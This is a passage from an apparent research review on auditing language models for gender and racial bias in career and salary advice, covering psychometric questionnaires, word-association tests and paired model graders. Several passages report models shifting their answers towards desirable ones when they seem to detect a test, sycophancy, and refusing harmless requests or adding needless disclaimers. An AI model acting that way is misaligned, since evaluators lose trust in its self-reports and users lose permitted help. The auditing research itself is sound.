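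The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a good single question only slightly shrinks the gap it measures. *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* estimates reliabilities above 0.70 for single questions about loneliness and cites 0.75 for self-esteem. At a reliability of 0.75, a true gap of 0.30 appears as 0.26. A longer scale with a reliability of 0.90 would show it as 0.28, and few studies could detect the difference between 0.26 and 0.28.

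These figures also show that researchers can estimate a single question's reliability, even though they can't calculate its internal consistency. One way is to repeat the question. *Teachers' Perception of Student Coping With Emergency Remote Instruction* describes another, which infers reliability from attenuation, the weakening of correlations by measurement error. If one question correlates at 0.60 with a longer scale whose reliability is 0.90, and both measure exactly the same thing, the question's reliability is 0.60² / 0.90, or 0.40.

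Test-retest estimates are easy to get from a model, but they measure only the variation between runs. If a model recommends $120,000 on every run, its test-retest reliability looks perfect even if a small change in wording would lower the figure to $110,000.

Another defence of single questions, that they keep surveys short, has little force for a model, which does not tire. People get bored or give up, and Paul Spector's *Short Measures* points out that diary studies ask them to answer the same questions again and again. For a model, extra questions require only more calls, and an auditor can often offset these by repeating each question fewer times.

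The argument about concreteness does apply to a recommended salary. The object is one job offer and the attribute is a dollar amount, which is itself the advice, so the auditor doesn't have to infer a hidden trait from it. One question can therefore support a claim such as "when asked what salary to request for this job, the model recommended $3,000 less to women." A claim about career advice in general, or even about pay advice alone, needs more questions, because the gap may differ between "What salary should I ask for?" and "What is the lowest offer I should accept?"

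### Asking users whether the advice was fair

Some audits might also ask the people who received the advice to rate how fair or trustworthy it was. A single rating of trust is hard to interpret, because a user who gives the advice 4 out of 5 may mean that it seemed competent, honest or safe to act on. Asking only one question does keep the survey short, which matters because people, unlike models, tire of surveys. *The relationship between perceived educational opportunity fairness and social trust* defends single questions in large household surveys and cites their long use for job satisfaction and for trust in other people, but trust in a particular piece of advice is less clearly defined.

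Answers to "Was this advice fair?" are even harder to interpret, because users see only the advice they received. Emily's rating shows how fair the advice seemed to her, which may affect whether she follows it, but she gave it without knowing that the model told Greg to ask for $5,000 more.

*The sequential mediating roles of self-esteem and life satisfaction* argues that random errors average out among its 5,966 respondents. That is true of a group's average rating, but a larger sample does not correct the attenuation of correlations. If trust and following the advice have a true correlation of 0.50, a trust question with a reliability of 0.40 will show a correlation of about 0.32, whether 600 or 60,000 people answer.

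A large sample also does not help if groups use the rating scale differently. Suppose men give the advice an average of 4.1 out of 5 and women give it 3.8. The women may have received worse advice, or they may give lower ratings to advice of the same quality. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard term, differential item functioning, for a question that unintentionally puts one group at an advantage or disadvantage. To detect it, researchers normally need other questions so that they can compare men and women with the same overall level of trust.

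A better survey would ask four or five specific questions, such as whether the advice took account of what the user wrote, whether the reasons made sense and whether the user would act on the advice. The researchers could ask some participants about the same advice again a few days later to estimate reliability. To find out what participants think of a gap between groups, the researchers would have to show them both answers in a counterfactual pair and say which one the model gave to the woman.

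## Psychological tests given to language models

Because a single question is a weak measure, psychologists have long used scales, which combine the answers to several questions into a score. There are well-known scales for sexism, racism and moral values, and a researcher can give one to a model in minutes. If the scores predicted how the model treats men and women, or Black and white users, an auditor could skip much of the work of writing vignettes.

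### What the tests measure in people

The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory has 22 statements. Half measure hostile sexism, which treats women as rivals trying to control men, and half measure benevolent sexism, which treats them as pure and in need of protection. People with high scores tend to judge female job applicants more harshly. The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale has eight questions about whether Black Americans still face discrimination, work hard enough, demand too much or have received more than they deserve. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 questions on how much a person values care, fairness, loyalty to a group, authority and purity. These questions have no right answers, but the responses might help predict the advice a model gives on a moral dilemma.

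| Test | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | "Women should be cherished and protected by men." | 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | "Over the past few years, blacks have gotten less than they deserve." | four degrees of agreement for most questions |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | "Justice is the most important requirement for a society." | 0 to 5, for agreement or relevance |
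| Implicit Association Test | sorting "Julia" and "office" with the same key | speed and accuracy |

In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words as fast as they can with two keys. In one round, women's names share a key with words about home, and in a second, with words about work. Psychologists assume that someone who is slower in the second round associates women more closely with home. People find it hard to control their speed, so psychologists use the test to detect associations that people would not admit to.

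A model can take the questionnaires almost unchanged by choosing a numbered option for each question. The association test needs a new design because a model's response time doesn't measure its associations.

### Seventeen models and three questionnaires

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave the three questionnaires to 17 models. Fifteen were open-weight, mostly from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, and the other two were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The researchers asked each question in a separate conversation and repeated the whole procedure five times.

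They also made three changes that should have had little effect. They reworded the questions, reversed the order of the answer options, and replaced the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark. For some of the models, the table gives the share of answers that stayed the same.

| Model and test | Reworded | Options reversed | Punctuation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, sexism | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
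| Gemma 3 1B, racism | 0.38 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, sexism | 0.41 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, racism | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Reversing the options changed the most answers in some of the small models. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% of its answers about sexism, and Gemma 3 1B kept none of its answers about racism. Random variation cannot explain this, because both models gave nearly the same answers when only the punctuation changed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, reversing the options changed about as many answers as changing the punctuation did, so most of those changes were probably random.

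Rewording changed between 12% and 67% of answers, depending on the model and the test. Jung and colleagues also gave both wordings to 144 Americans, who were inconsistent too, and most models fell within the normal human range.

Scores on the tests also correlated with each other as they do in people. Models that scored higher for racism tended to score higher for sexism (a correlation of 0.47). Benevolent sexism correlated positively with respect for authority (0.43), and hostile sexism correlated negatively with fairness (−0.37). These figures are imprecise because there were only 17 models. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between racism and sexism runs from about −0.01 to 0.78, and the other two intervals also include zero.

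### Letters, neighbourhoods and advice

Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with what the models did in three ordinary tasks. They excluded one model that could not follow the instructions, which left 16.

To test for sexism, the researchers had each model write 24 reference letters for a woman called Kelly and 24 for a man called Joseph, using the same ages and occupations for both. They grouped each model's letters by name and counted words in five categories, such as ability ("talent") and warmth ("caring"). For each category they calculated an odds ratio, which compares how common the words are in the two sets of letters and exceeds 1 when the difference follows the stereotype. A model's score is the average of its five ratios, so 1 means no stereotyped difference overall. The models scored between 1.42 and 1.75.

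In the racism task, the models recommended neighbourhoods in ten US cities to users who described themselves as Black or white. The score was the difference in prosperity between the neighbourhoods recommended to each group, measured by an index of income, rent, unemployment and similar figures. In the moral foundations task, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to report an underperforming colleague, and GPT-4o judged which value the advice supported.

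None of the questionnaires predicted behaviour well. The correlation between scores and behaviour was weak or negative for every moral foundation. It was negative for sexism and racism, so models with better scores on those questionnaires tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the sexism inventory but wrote the most stereotyped letters of all 16 models.

The behavioural measures also have problems. The word list for warmth includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so letters about a woman score higher because of grammar alone. For example, two 1,000-word letters might be identical except for pronouns, with 20 other words from the list in each. If Kelly's letter contains "her" 25 times and Joseph's contains "him" 5 times and "his" 20 times, the odds ratio for warmth is (45/955) / (25/975), or 1.84. Averaging this with four categories at exactly 1 gives a sexism score of 1.17,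 even though the letters describe both people in the same way.

The housing scores rose with model size, from 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B to 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B, and from 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B to 2.37 for Gemma 3 27B. The smallest models may contain too little information about the neighbourhoods to steer anyone. Users stated their race outright, which a model may treat as a request for tailored advice.

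With 16 models, even a correlation of −0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.75 to 0.12. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on the questionnaires, but it doesn't establish that a low sexism score is a warning sign.

### How tests can agree with each other and still fail

Two tests can correlate because they share a cause unrelated to the behaviour of interest. Developers train models to reject offensive statements, and some models do so more readily than others. Suppose a model's score on each questionnaire is the sum of this readiness and an independent random error with the same variance. Half the variance in each score is then shared, so the two questionnaires correlate at 0.5, close to the 0.47 that Jung and colleagues found. But a request for a reference letter contains no offensive statement to reject. If readiness doesn't affect how the model writes the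 letter, neither questionnaire will correlate with the letters.

Jung and colleagues suggest that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger safeguards that a letter for Kelly does not. They also suspect that the answer format affects the results, because people rarely ask chatbots to choose from a numbered scale.

A shared cause of this kind could also produce the negative correlations. If larger models are better at recognising offensive statements and know more about neighbourhoods, they will have lower racism scores and steer users more. This could happen even if the questionnaire does not measure racism in reverse.

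### Agreeing with everything and making a good impression

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Test designers guard against it by reversing some statements, so that agreeing with them lowers the score. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory reverses only 6 of its 22 statements. A model that strongly agreed with every statement would therefore average 16 × 5 / 22, or 3.6 out of 5, and one that strongly disagreed with every statement would average 1.4. Neither score would measure the model's sexism. If half the statements were reversed, both models would score 2.5.

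Models sometimes agree with contradictory statements. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, cites a study in which models endorsed both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". He distinguishes this from sycophancy, in which a model adapts its answer to what a particular user believes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises one test for acquiescence that added "don't you agree" to questions, because a "yes" to such a question can be ambiguous.

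Socially desirable answering means choosing the answer that makes a good impression. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) describes earlier work in which models' personality scores moved towards the desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they answered more questions. The shift was larger in more capable models, which seemed to detect that they were taking a test. Asking each question in a separate conversation reduces this effect, but a single statement about women may be enough to reveal the test's purpose.

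Both tendencies can change which answers go together. In people, answers to personality questions fall into groups. Someone who enjoys parties usually also likes meeting strangers, but may or may not be tidy. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding these groups, called factors, and the best-known personality tests have five. Jung and colleagues cite two studies that looked for the factors found in people in models' answers and found arbitrary groups instead. Lin explains that this can happen when a model gives the desirable answer to nearly every question. The answers then all rise and fall together, which raises Cronbach's alpha but merges the separate traits into one.

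Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a model's answers lack the factor structure a test is expected to show. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that a test calibrated on people does not measure the same trait in a model unless researchers validate it again. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) makes the milder claim that the test may be at fault and that a redesigned one might still detect the trait.

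### A questionnaire written for models

Contreras tested the milder view directly. He wrote 300 questions about model behaviors such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing too easily. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5 and 60 were short scenarios with four options. Twenty-five models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered every question 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

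The answers to the 240 statements formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras kept the 100 statements that fitted them best. Almost the same factors appeared in both halves of the data, and most of them survived when he left out any one developer's models. Reliability was very high, with alpha at 0.93 or above for every factor. The five-factor structure did worse on stricter tests, so it may not be the only sensible way to group the answers. But the questionnaire avoids the most obvious fault of the borrowed ones, because its statements describe behaviour that models actually show.

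He then checked the scores against the models' behaviour. Each model answered 20 everyday requests five times, for a total of 2,500 answers. Three language models rated all 2,500 on the five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
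| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The second column shows that people and model graders largely agreed on how the models differed. The models' self-descriptions had almost no relation to those differences. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.9 standard deviations more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

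Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is fairly high given how noisy the human ratings were, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Models that called themselves verbose also did not write noticeably longer answers (the correlation with word count was 0.12). Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The evidence is firmer for the average across traits, where the interval's upper limit is 0.18.

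The results make it less likely that the human questionnaires alone explain the gap that Jung and colleagues found, but the answer format could still be a cause. Contreras compared how the models ranked on the statements and on the scenarios, which covered the same topics, and found that the rankings were unrelated (an average correlation of −0.07). Models may answer rating scales differently from everything else.

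The results also depend on whether people or other models provide the ratings used for comparison. For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with other models' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. If Contreras had used only model graders, this part of the questionnaire would have looked valid.

### Biased associations in models that reject stereotypes

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested models without asking them to describe themselves. They started with standard bias tests, which GPT-4 passed easily. For example, when a question did not contain enough information to decide between two people, its answer stated this 98% of the time.

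Their Word Association Test gives the model two names and a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding", "office", "salary" and "relatives". For each word the model must write either "Julia" or "Ben". The score is

(share of home words given to Julia) + (share of work words given to Ben) − 1.

It runs from −1, for a complete reversal of the stereotype, to 1, for a perfect match, and random answers average 0. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of words each name received, which gives slightly different results from the paper's own worked example. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the version given here.)

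In one run, GPT-4 assigned "girl" to five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" to five of seven sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. A model choosing at random would score at least that high about 9% of the time, so this run alone is weak evidence. In another run, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", which a model choosing at random would do once in 65,536 runs on average.

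Bai and colleagues tested eight models, all since superseded, on 21 stereotypes with 33,600 prompts. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21. Later studies also found bias. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven models showed no bias when asked directly but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* used word lists on medical topics and found an average bias score of 0.38. Larger models tended to score higher, with 0.45 for GPT-4o and 0.22 for Qwen3-0.6B. Bai and colleagues also found higher scores in larger models.

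Some of the racial result may come from the words used in the test. "Black" and "white" are also colours, and many English phrases use "black" to mean something bad. When the test used African names instead of the word "black", the bias was smaller, and Hispanic and Asian names produced none. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training increases this kind of bias because it makes models less aware of race. If a model does not connect "black" with people, its safety training would not stop it from pairing the word with something bad.

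### From associations to decisions

A biased word list matters to users only if it goes with biased advice, so Bai and colleagues wrote a matching set of decision tasks. In one, the model invents short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple running two workshops, and then recommends which of them should lead the wedding workshop and which the management workshop. The models made the stereotypical choice more than half the time for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though the bias was weaker than in the word test. In hiring, GPT-4 tended to suggest the executive job for the white candidate and the secretarial job for the Black one.

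Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 both tasks in one prompt to see whether the two measures were linked. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. If a model with a score of 0 made such decisions 50% of the time, a model with a score of 1 would make them 73% of the time.

This link is probably stronger than it would be in ordinary use. GPT-4 had just written "management – Ben" when it had to choose someone for the management workshop, and models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. The decisions also involved the same ideas as the word lists, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. A better test would measure associations in one conversation and salary advice in another.

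GPT-4's decisions were less biased when it considered one person at a time than when it chose between two. In the single-person version, it agreed 91% of the time that a woman should study science and 100% of the time that she should study humanities. This version is closer to what most people who ask for career advice would experience, because they ask about themselves. The paired version is more like a manager dividing work between two employees.

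### Is it implicit bias?

In psychology, an implicit attitude operates automatically, often against a person's stated beliefs. The human test relies on speed to detect it, whereas the Word Association Test has no time limit and the model writes down every choice. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) argues that "indirect" is a better word than "implicit", because the test avoids asking for an opinion but does not show that the answer is automatic. Bai and colleagues themselves warn against comparing the scores with those of people, and say that the test does not assess whether anything is conscious or unconscious.

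A person given the same list might also write "wedding – Julia", because the task seems to call for matching words that go together. The instructions do not require the pairs to be fair, and the model cannot answer "neither". The result shows that the model has learned the stereotype and will use it when it has little other information, but not that it holds a hidden opinion about women.

Evidence on whether models can identify the bias is mixed. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately pointed out the stereotypes in its own word pairs when asked whether it could be wrong. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 check its answers, it mostly failed to identify the stereotypes in them. The two studies used different questions, and perhaps different versions of the model, so the contrast is hard to interpret.

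In a statistics blog post, *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica (2024) doubts that such results should surprise anyone. A model learns from a vast amount of text in which women and weddings appear together, and later training cannot remove every such link without also removing harmless or accurate ones. She suggests judging a demonstration of bias by how likely people are to send similar prompts. By that standard, a word-pairing game matters much less than a request to rank job applicants.

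The association test is still useful in an audit because it takes few resources and can help the auditor decide where to look for bias. If a model pairs "leader" with Ben in every run, the auditor has a good reason to include promotion and management in the vignettes. A score of zero, however, would not justify leaving those topics out.

### Turning a scale into a test of behaviour

Jung and colleagues recommend keeping the theory behind the human scales and replacing the questions with realistic tasks. Lin similarly proposes "computational analogs", which keep the role a trait plays in a theory without assuming that a model has human feelings or motives.

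The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory measures benevolent sexism with statements about protecting women. To test for it in career advice, an auditor could instead write prompts in which Emily and Greg describe the same offer of a demanding job abroad, and count how often the model warns each of them about stress, safety or time away from family. If 40% of the answers to Emily contain such a warning and 25% of those to Greg do, the model is more protective of women in this situation. The theory behind the inventory also covers hostile sexism, which the auditor could test for with a second set of prompts. For example, Emily and Greg could each complain about an unfair manager, and the auditor could count how often the model suggests that they are overreacting.

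Such tests take longer to build than a questionnaire, and each covers only a few situations. Scoring can also go wrong, as it did with the pronouns in the reference letters. But a difference between the advice for Emily and Greg is a finding even if the theory turns out to be wrong, while a questionnaire score is useful only if it predicts something.

### One respondent or a population

Psychologists validate a test on a sample of people, but it is unclear what the sample should be for a language model. Jung and colleagues treated each model as one individual, so 17 models gave them 17 respondents. This matches how most researchers interpret the scores, but the sample is small and includes several versions of the same model.

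Other researchers simulate a population with one model by giving it different personas, such as a retired teacher or a shy student. Jung and colleagues cite a study that used this method and found a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. That result may depend on the personas, because a prompt that describes someone as talkative will make the answers about parties and meeting strangers agree with each other, whatever the model would answer without it.

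Counting repeated answers as separate people is the least defensible option, a mistake Lin describes. Suppose ten models each answer an association test 100 times, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between models and 0.7 between runs. Treating the 1,000 scores as independent gives a standard error of about 0.02 for the average. The correct standard error for a claim about models in general is √(0.2²/10 + 0.7²/1,000), or about 0.07. Contreras avoided the problem by weighting the repeated runs so that each model counted once.

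Researchers have not agreed on which differences between language models should count as the equivalent of differences between people. An audit of a single chatbot can largely avoid this question, because its conclusions apply to one configuration and it samples cases rather than models. The question matters when an auditor wants to show that a questionnaire works for language models in general, which requires testing many models that differ in more than size.

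## Scoring advice written in ordinary prose

An auditor who tests behaviour usually has to turn pages of prose into numbers without losing evidence of bias. Suppose Emily and Greg ask how to negotiate the same job offer, and the model tells both to request $130,000. It then suggests that Emily ask for remote work and parental leave, and that Greg ask for company shares and relocation costs. An audit that recorded only the salary, or only whether the model advised negotiating, would find no gap. But Greg is now more likely to ask for shares, which may be worth more than a few thousand dollars of salary.

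Neither answer looks wrong by itself, so auditors have to compare the two groups' answers. They can count recommendations, count words from a fixed list, ask people to rate the answers, or have another language model grade them.

### Counting recommendations

The first of Born and colleagues' two studies was exploratory. They modelled its open-ended questions on what mid-level and senior professionals had asked an AI negotiation coach during courses at two American universities. Users stated their gender outright, and the 6,000 answers contained an average of about 23 negotiable terms each.

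Software extracted the terms and grouped phrases with similar meanings, and the researchers then checked the groups by hand. The grouping can affect the result. If "maternity leave" and "paternity leave" are counted separately, each will appear almost entirely in advice to one sex. Merging them into "parental leave" shows whether the model raises the subject more often with women. Advice to women contained 69% of the mentions of parental leave and 68% of those of mental health support and wellness programmes, but only 39% of those of stock options and 36% of those of severance pay. Standard terms such as retirement and health benefits were split about evenly between the sexes.

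These percentages don't show how many users get different advice. Suppose a model mentions childcare to 8% of women and 2% of men. Women receive 80% of the mentions, although 92% of women never see one. If the model mentions remote work to 90% of women and 70% of men, women receive only 56% of the mentions, but the gap is 20 percentage points instead of 6. An auditor should therefore also report the share of answers that contain each recommendation. The standard terms may have looked balanced partly because a term that appears in nearly every answer can't favour either group by much.

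### Ranking a fixed list

Born and colleagues preregistered the hypotheses for their second study. In 80,000 queries about candidates with male or female names, they had four models recommend a salary and rank 25 terms taken from the first study. Every answer covers the same terms, so scoring doesn't require extracting anything from prose.

Besides recommending higher salaries for men, by $1,594 to $15,915 depending on the model, all four models ranked the terms differently for men and women. The study reports odds ratios, where a value above 1 means that the models gave the term higher priority for women. For remote or hybrid work the ratio was 2.32. A ratio of that size would turn a 50% chance of a high ranking for a man into a 70% chance for a woman. Flexible hours had a ratio of 1.61, relocation assistance 0.63 and salary increases 0.75. Several terms appeared in both studies:

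| Term | Share of free-form mentions in advice to women | Odds ratio in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Parental leave | 69% | 2.26 |
| Severance package | 36% | 0.73 |
| Stock options or equity | 39% | 0.61 |
| Wellness programmes | 68% (with mental health support) | no significant difference |

The last row shows that a fixed list can give a different result from free prose. A model may rank wellness programmes equally low for everyone when they are on the list, but bring them up unprompted mainly with women.

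In total, the models gave 10 terms significantly higher priority for women and 14 for men. That count probably exaggerates the number of separate biases, because one term can rise in a ranking only if others fall. If a model moves remote work from tenth place to third for women and keeps the other terms in the same order, seven of them each drop one place. With 80,000 queries, even these small shifts can be statistically significant.

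The cases and names also limit the findings. The first study deliberately gave the model little information about the candidate, which left it more room to rely on a stereotype. A user who writes that she has no children and wants the highest possible pay might get less gendered advice. The second study used only names associated with white people, so it doesn't show how advice to Lakisha would compare with advice to Emily.

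### Asking people what the differences mean

A count shows that advice differs, but not whether the difference follows a stereotype. To test this, Born and colleagues asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each of the 25 terms with the traditional role of breadwinner (down to −10) or caregiver (up to +10). They compared these ratings with how much more importance the models gave each term for men than for women. The correlation was −0.71, so the more closely people associated a term with caregiving, the less the models tended to prioritise it for men relative to women.

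The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.86 to −0.45. It is wide despite the 80,000 queries because the correlation is calculated from only 25 terms. The method still saves a lot of work, since people rated 25 terms instead of thousands of answers.

The correlation is good evidence that the models' priorities match a widely shared stereotype. It doesn't show that the advice is bad for women, because the models may be predicting what women want on average. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has stated no preference is still discrimination, even if the average is accurate. They also cite research in which men's and women's stated preferences for family-friendly terms moved closer together once the long-term cost in pay was clear. Neither of their own studies measured what users did with the models' advice, so we don't know whether the advice would lead to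 different contracts.

### Word lists

A word list is the simplest way to score prose. The auditor chooses words such as "caring" and "talent" in advance, and software counts them in the advice given to each group. Anyone can repeat the count and get the same result. But the software ignores context, so "don't accept flexible hours instead of a raise" counts as a mention of flexibility. The list can also be faulty. For example, one list for reference letters included "her" and "him" but not "his".

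Word lists and language models can also measure different things under the same name. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models score transcripts of companies' earnings calls and compared the average scores with established word-list measures. The correlation was only about 0.3 for sentiment and political risk, and about 0.55 at best. Neither method provides the true value, so an auditor who switches from one to the other may be measuring something different.

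### Comparing pairs with a model grader

Reading thousands of answers takes people a long time, so many audits use a model grader instead. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* has its grader score each text alone, from 0 to 99, for unfair or stereotyped content. This method can catch an insult, but it would probably miss the bias in Emily's advice, because suggesting parental leave isn't unfair in itself. The grader has to see Greg's answer too to detect that bias.

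Eloundou and colleagues developed a paired method at OpenAI in 2024. They took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations, generated answers for users with different names, and had GPT-4o compare the answers two at a time. GPT-4o was given the request and both answers, and judged whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would.

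The researchers did not tell GPT-4o which group had received which answer. In earlier versions of the instructions they did, and GPT-4o labelled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the groups, it often contradicted itself by calling the swapped version harmful too. They also ran every comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averaged the results in case GPT-4o favoured whichever answer came first.

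Even a perfect grader would find stereotypes in the answers of an unbiased model. Suppose a model suggests a teaching project half the time and an engineering project half the time, whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs, the woman will get teaching and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another 25% the reverse will happen. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of forward ones, which gives zero here. If women get the teaching project with probability *p* and men with probability *q*, the net rate is

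*p*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* − *q*.

With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4, forward stereotypes make up 36% of pairs and reverse ones 16%. The net rate is 20%, which equals the difference between the two groups' rates, *p* − *q*.

Subtraction also removes many of the grader's own mistakes, as long as the grader isn't told the groups and so errs equally often in both directions. Suppose 10 of 10,000 pairs contain a real stereotype and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 100. About 50 of these errors will point each way and cancel out, but chance will often leave a surplus of ten or so in one direction, as large as the real effect. Measuring a rate this low takes far more than 10,000 pairs.

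### What OpenAI found

Eloundou and colleagues tested models that are now obsolete. On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks. It exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked to write a story, but stayed below 1% on every task for the newer models. The accuracy and clarity of the answers did not differ significantly between groups.

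The overall figure is a poor measure of stereotyping in advice because it averages over every kind of request, including many in which a stereotype could not arise. It also depends on how the model receives the user's name. The rate of harmful stereotypes was about twice as high when the name was stored in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in the user's custom instructions.

The researchers compared GPT-4o's ratings with the average ratings of people recruited online, who saw the same pairs and were not told the groups either.

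| Groups compared | Correlation between GPT-4o and people | Pairs rated in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

The study generally found fewer harmful racial stereotypes than gender ones, but the weaker agreement on race makes that result less certain. GPT-4o may have missed stereotypes that people would notice, or flagged differences that they would ignore. Even for gender, agreement in everyday use is probably lower than 0.86. The researchers chose 50 pairs that covered the full range of ratings, and extreme cases are easier to agree on than the nearly identical answers that make up most real traffic.

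Graders from other companies did no better overall, and a grader that works well for one comparison may be useless for another. On gender, the correlation with people was 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.82 for Llama 3.1 405B. On Hispanic and white pairs, it was 0.69 for Llama 3.1 405B, about twice GPT-4o's figure, and 0.00 for Claude 3 Opus.

Eloundou and colleagues also used GPT-4o to look for differences that nobody had specified in advance. They gave it seven requests at a time with their paired answers, and it proposed features that differed, such as "uses simpler language". It then merged the duplicates and checked every pair for each remaining feature. People often disagreed with its judgments. For one pair of grammar corrections, GPT-4o's output rated it as certain that the first answer used simpler language, but people leaned slightly towards the second. The researchers present these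 results as a proof of concept. The method is more useful for suggesting features to count than for measuring how often they occur.

### Later versions of the test

OpenAI still used the method in 2026, in the system card (a safety report published with a new model) for GPT-5.6. The test has more than 600 prompts, in which a user gives a name, such as "Hi, I'm Ashley", and then makes a request, such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o was still the grader, and the test compared only male and female names.

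OpenAI chose prompts that had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o mini, and it divides the score by ten to estimate bias in typical use. Keeping the prompts and grader fixed makes it easier to compare successive models. But a newer model may be biased on prompts that produced little bias in GPT-4o mini, and its bias on the chosen prompts may no longer be ten times its bias on ordinary ones.

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) extends the comparison to more than two users. Its grader reads the answers to several personas side by side and scores the bias from 1 (none) to 5 (explicit discrimination or stereotyping). It separately scores whether the model refused to answer any persona and how relevant the bias is, since a user may have asked for a list of stereotypes. The bias score doesn't show which persona was favored, so random differences can't cancel out, and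 an unbiased model could average more than 1 just because its answers vary. An auditor who uses such a score should also grade sets of answers that all went to the same persona, to find the score that random variation alone produces.

### How consistent graders are

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested whether graders give stable scores. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The researchers used it to separate the quality of a text from the habits of its grader. In their model, the probability that a text scores at least *k* is

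P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*θ* − *β*<sub>k</sub>))),

where *θ* is the text's underlying quality, *β*<sub>k</sub> is the threshold for a score of *k*, and *α* is how sharply the grader distinguishes between better and worse texts. Suppose *θ* is 1, *α* is 2 and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5. The text then has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If a typo in the grader's instructions raises the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50%, although the text is the same.

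The researchers introduced typos, line breaks and synonyms into the instructions given to seven graders, which rated summaries, conversations, chatbot answers and images. They checked whether each grader measured consistently across these versions, and whether at least 70% of the variation in its quality estimates reflected real differences between texts. No grader passed both checks on every criterion. GPT-4o passed on the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries, but failed on their coherence because its ratings depended too much on the wording of the instructions.

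More detailed instructions generally made the graders more consistent. Asking for reasoning before the score helped some of them further, including GPT-4o, but made GPT-4o mini less consistent. Five-point scales gave more reliable scores than three-point scales, but seven-point scales brought no consistent further gain. None of the tasks involved bias, so these results suggest what an auditor should test but don't establish how well any model grades advice.

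Boustanifar and Mansouri examined how much the choice of grader matters. They gave identical instructions to inexpensive models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and had them score 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the calls was 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.32 for integrity. The lowest correlation, 0.23, was for a measure with an explicit rule, which was to count specific details such as names and dates and divide by the length of the text. Models may be bad at counting in long texts, but the result shows that a precise rule doesn't guarantee agreement. Two models also agreed no better when both reported high confidence.

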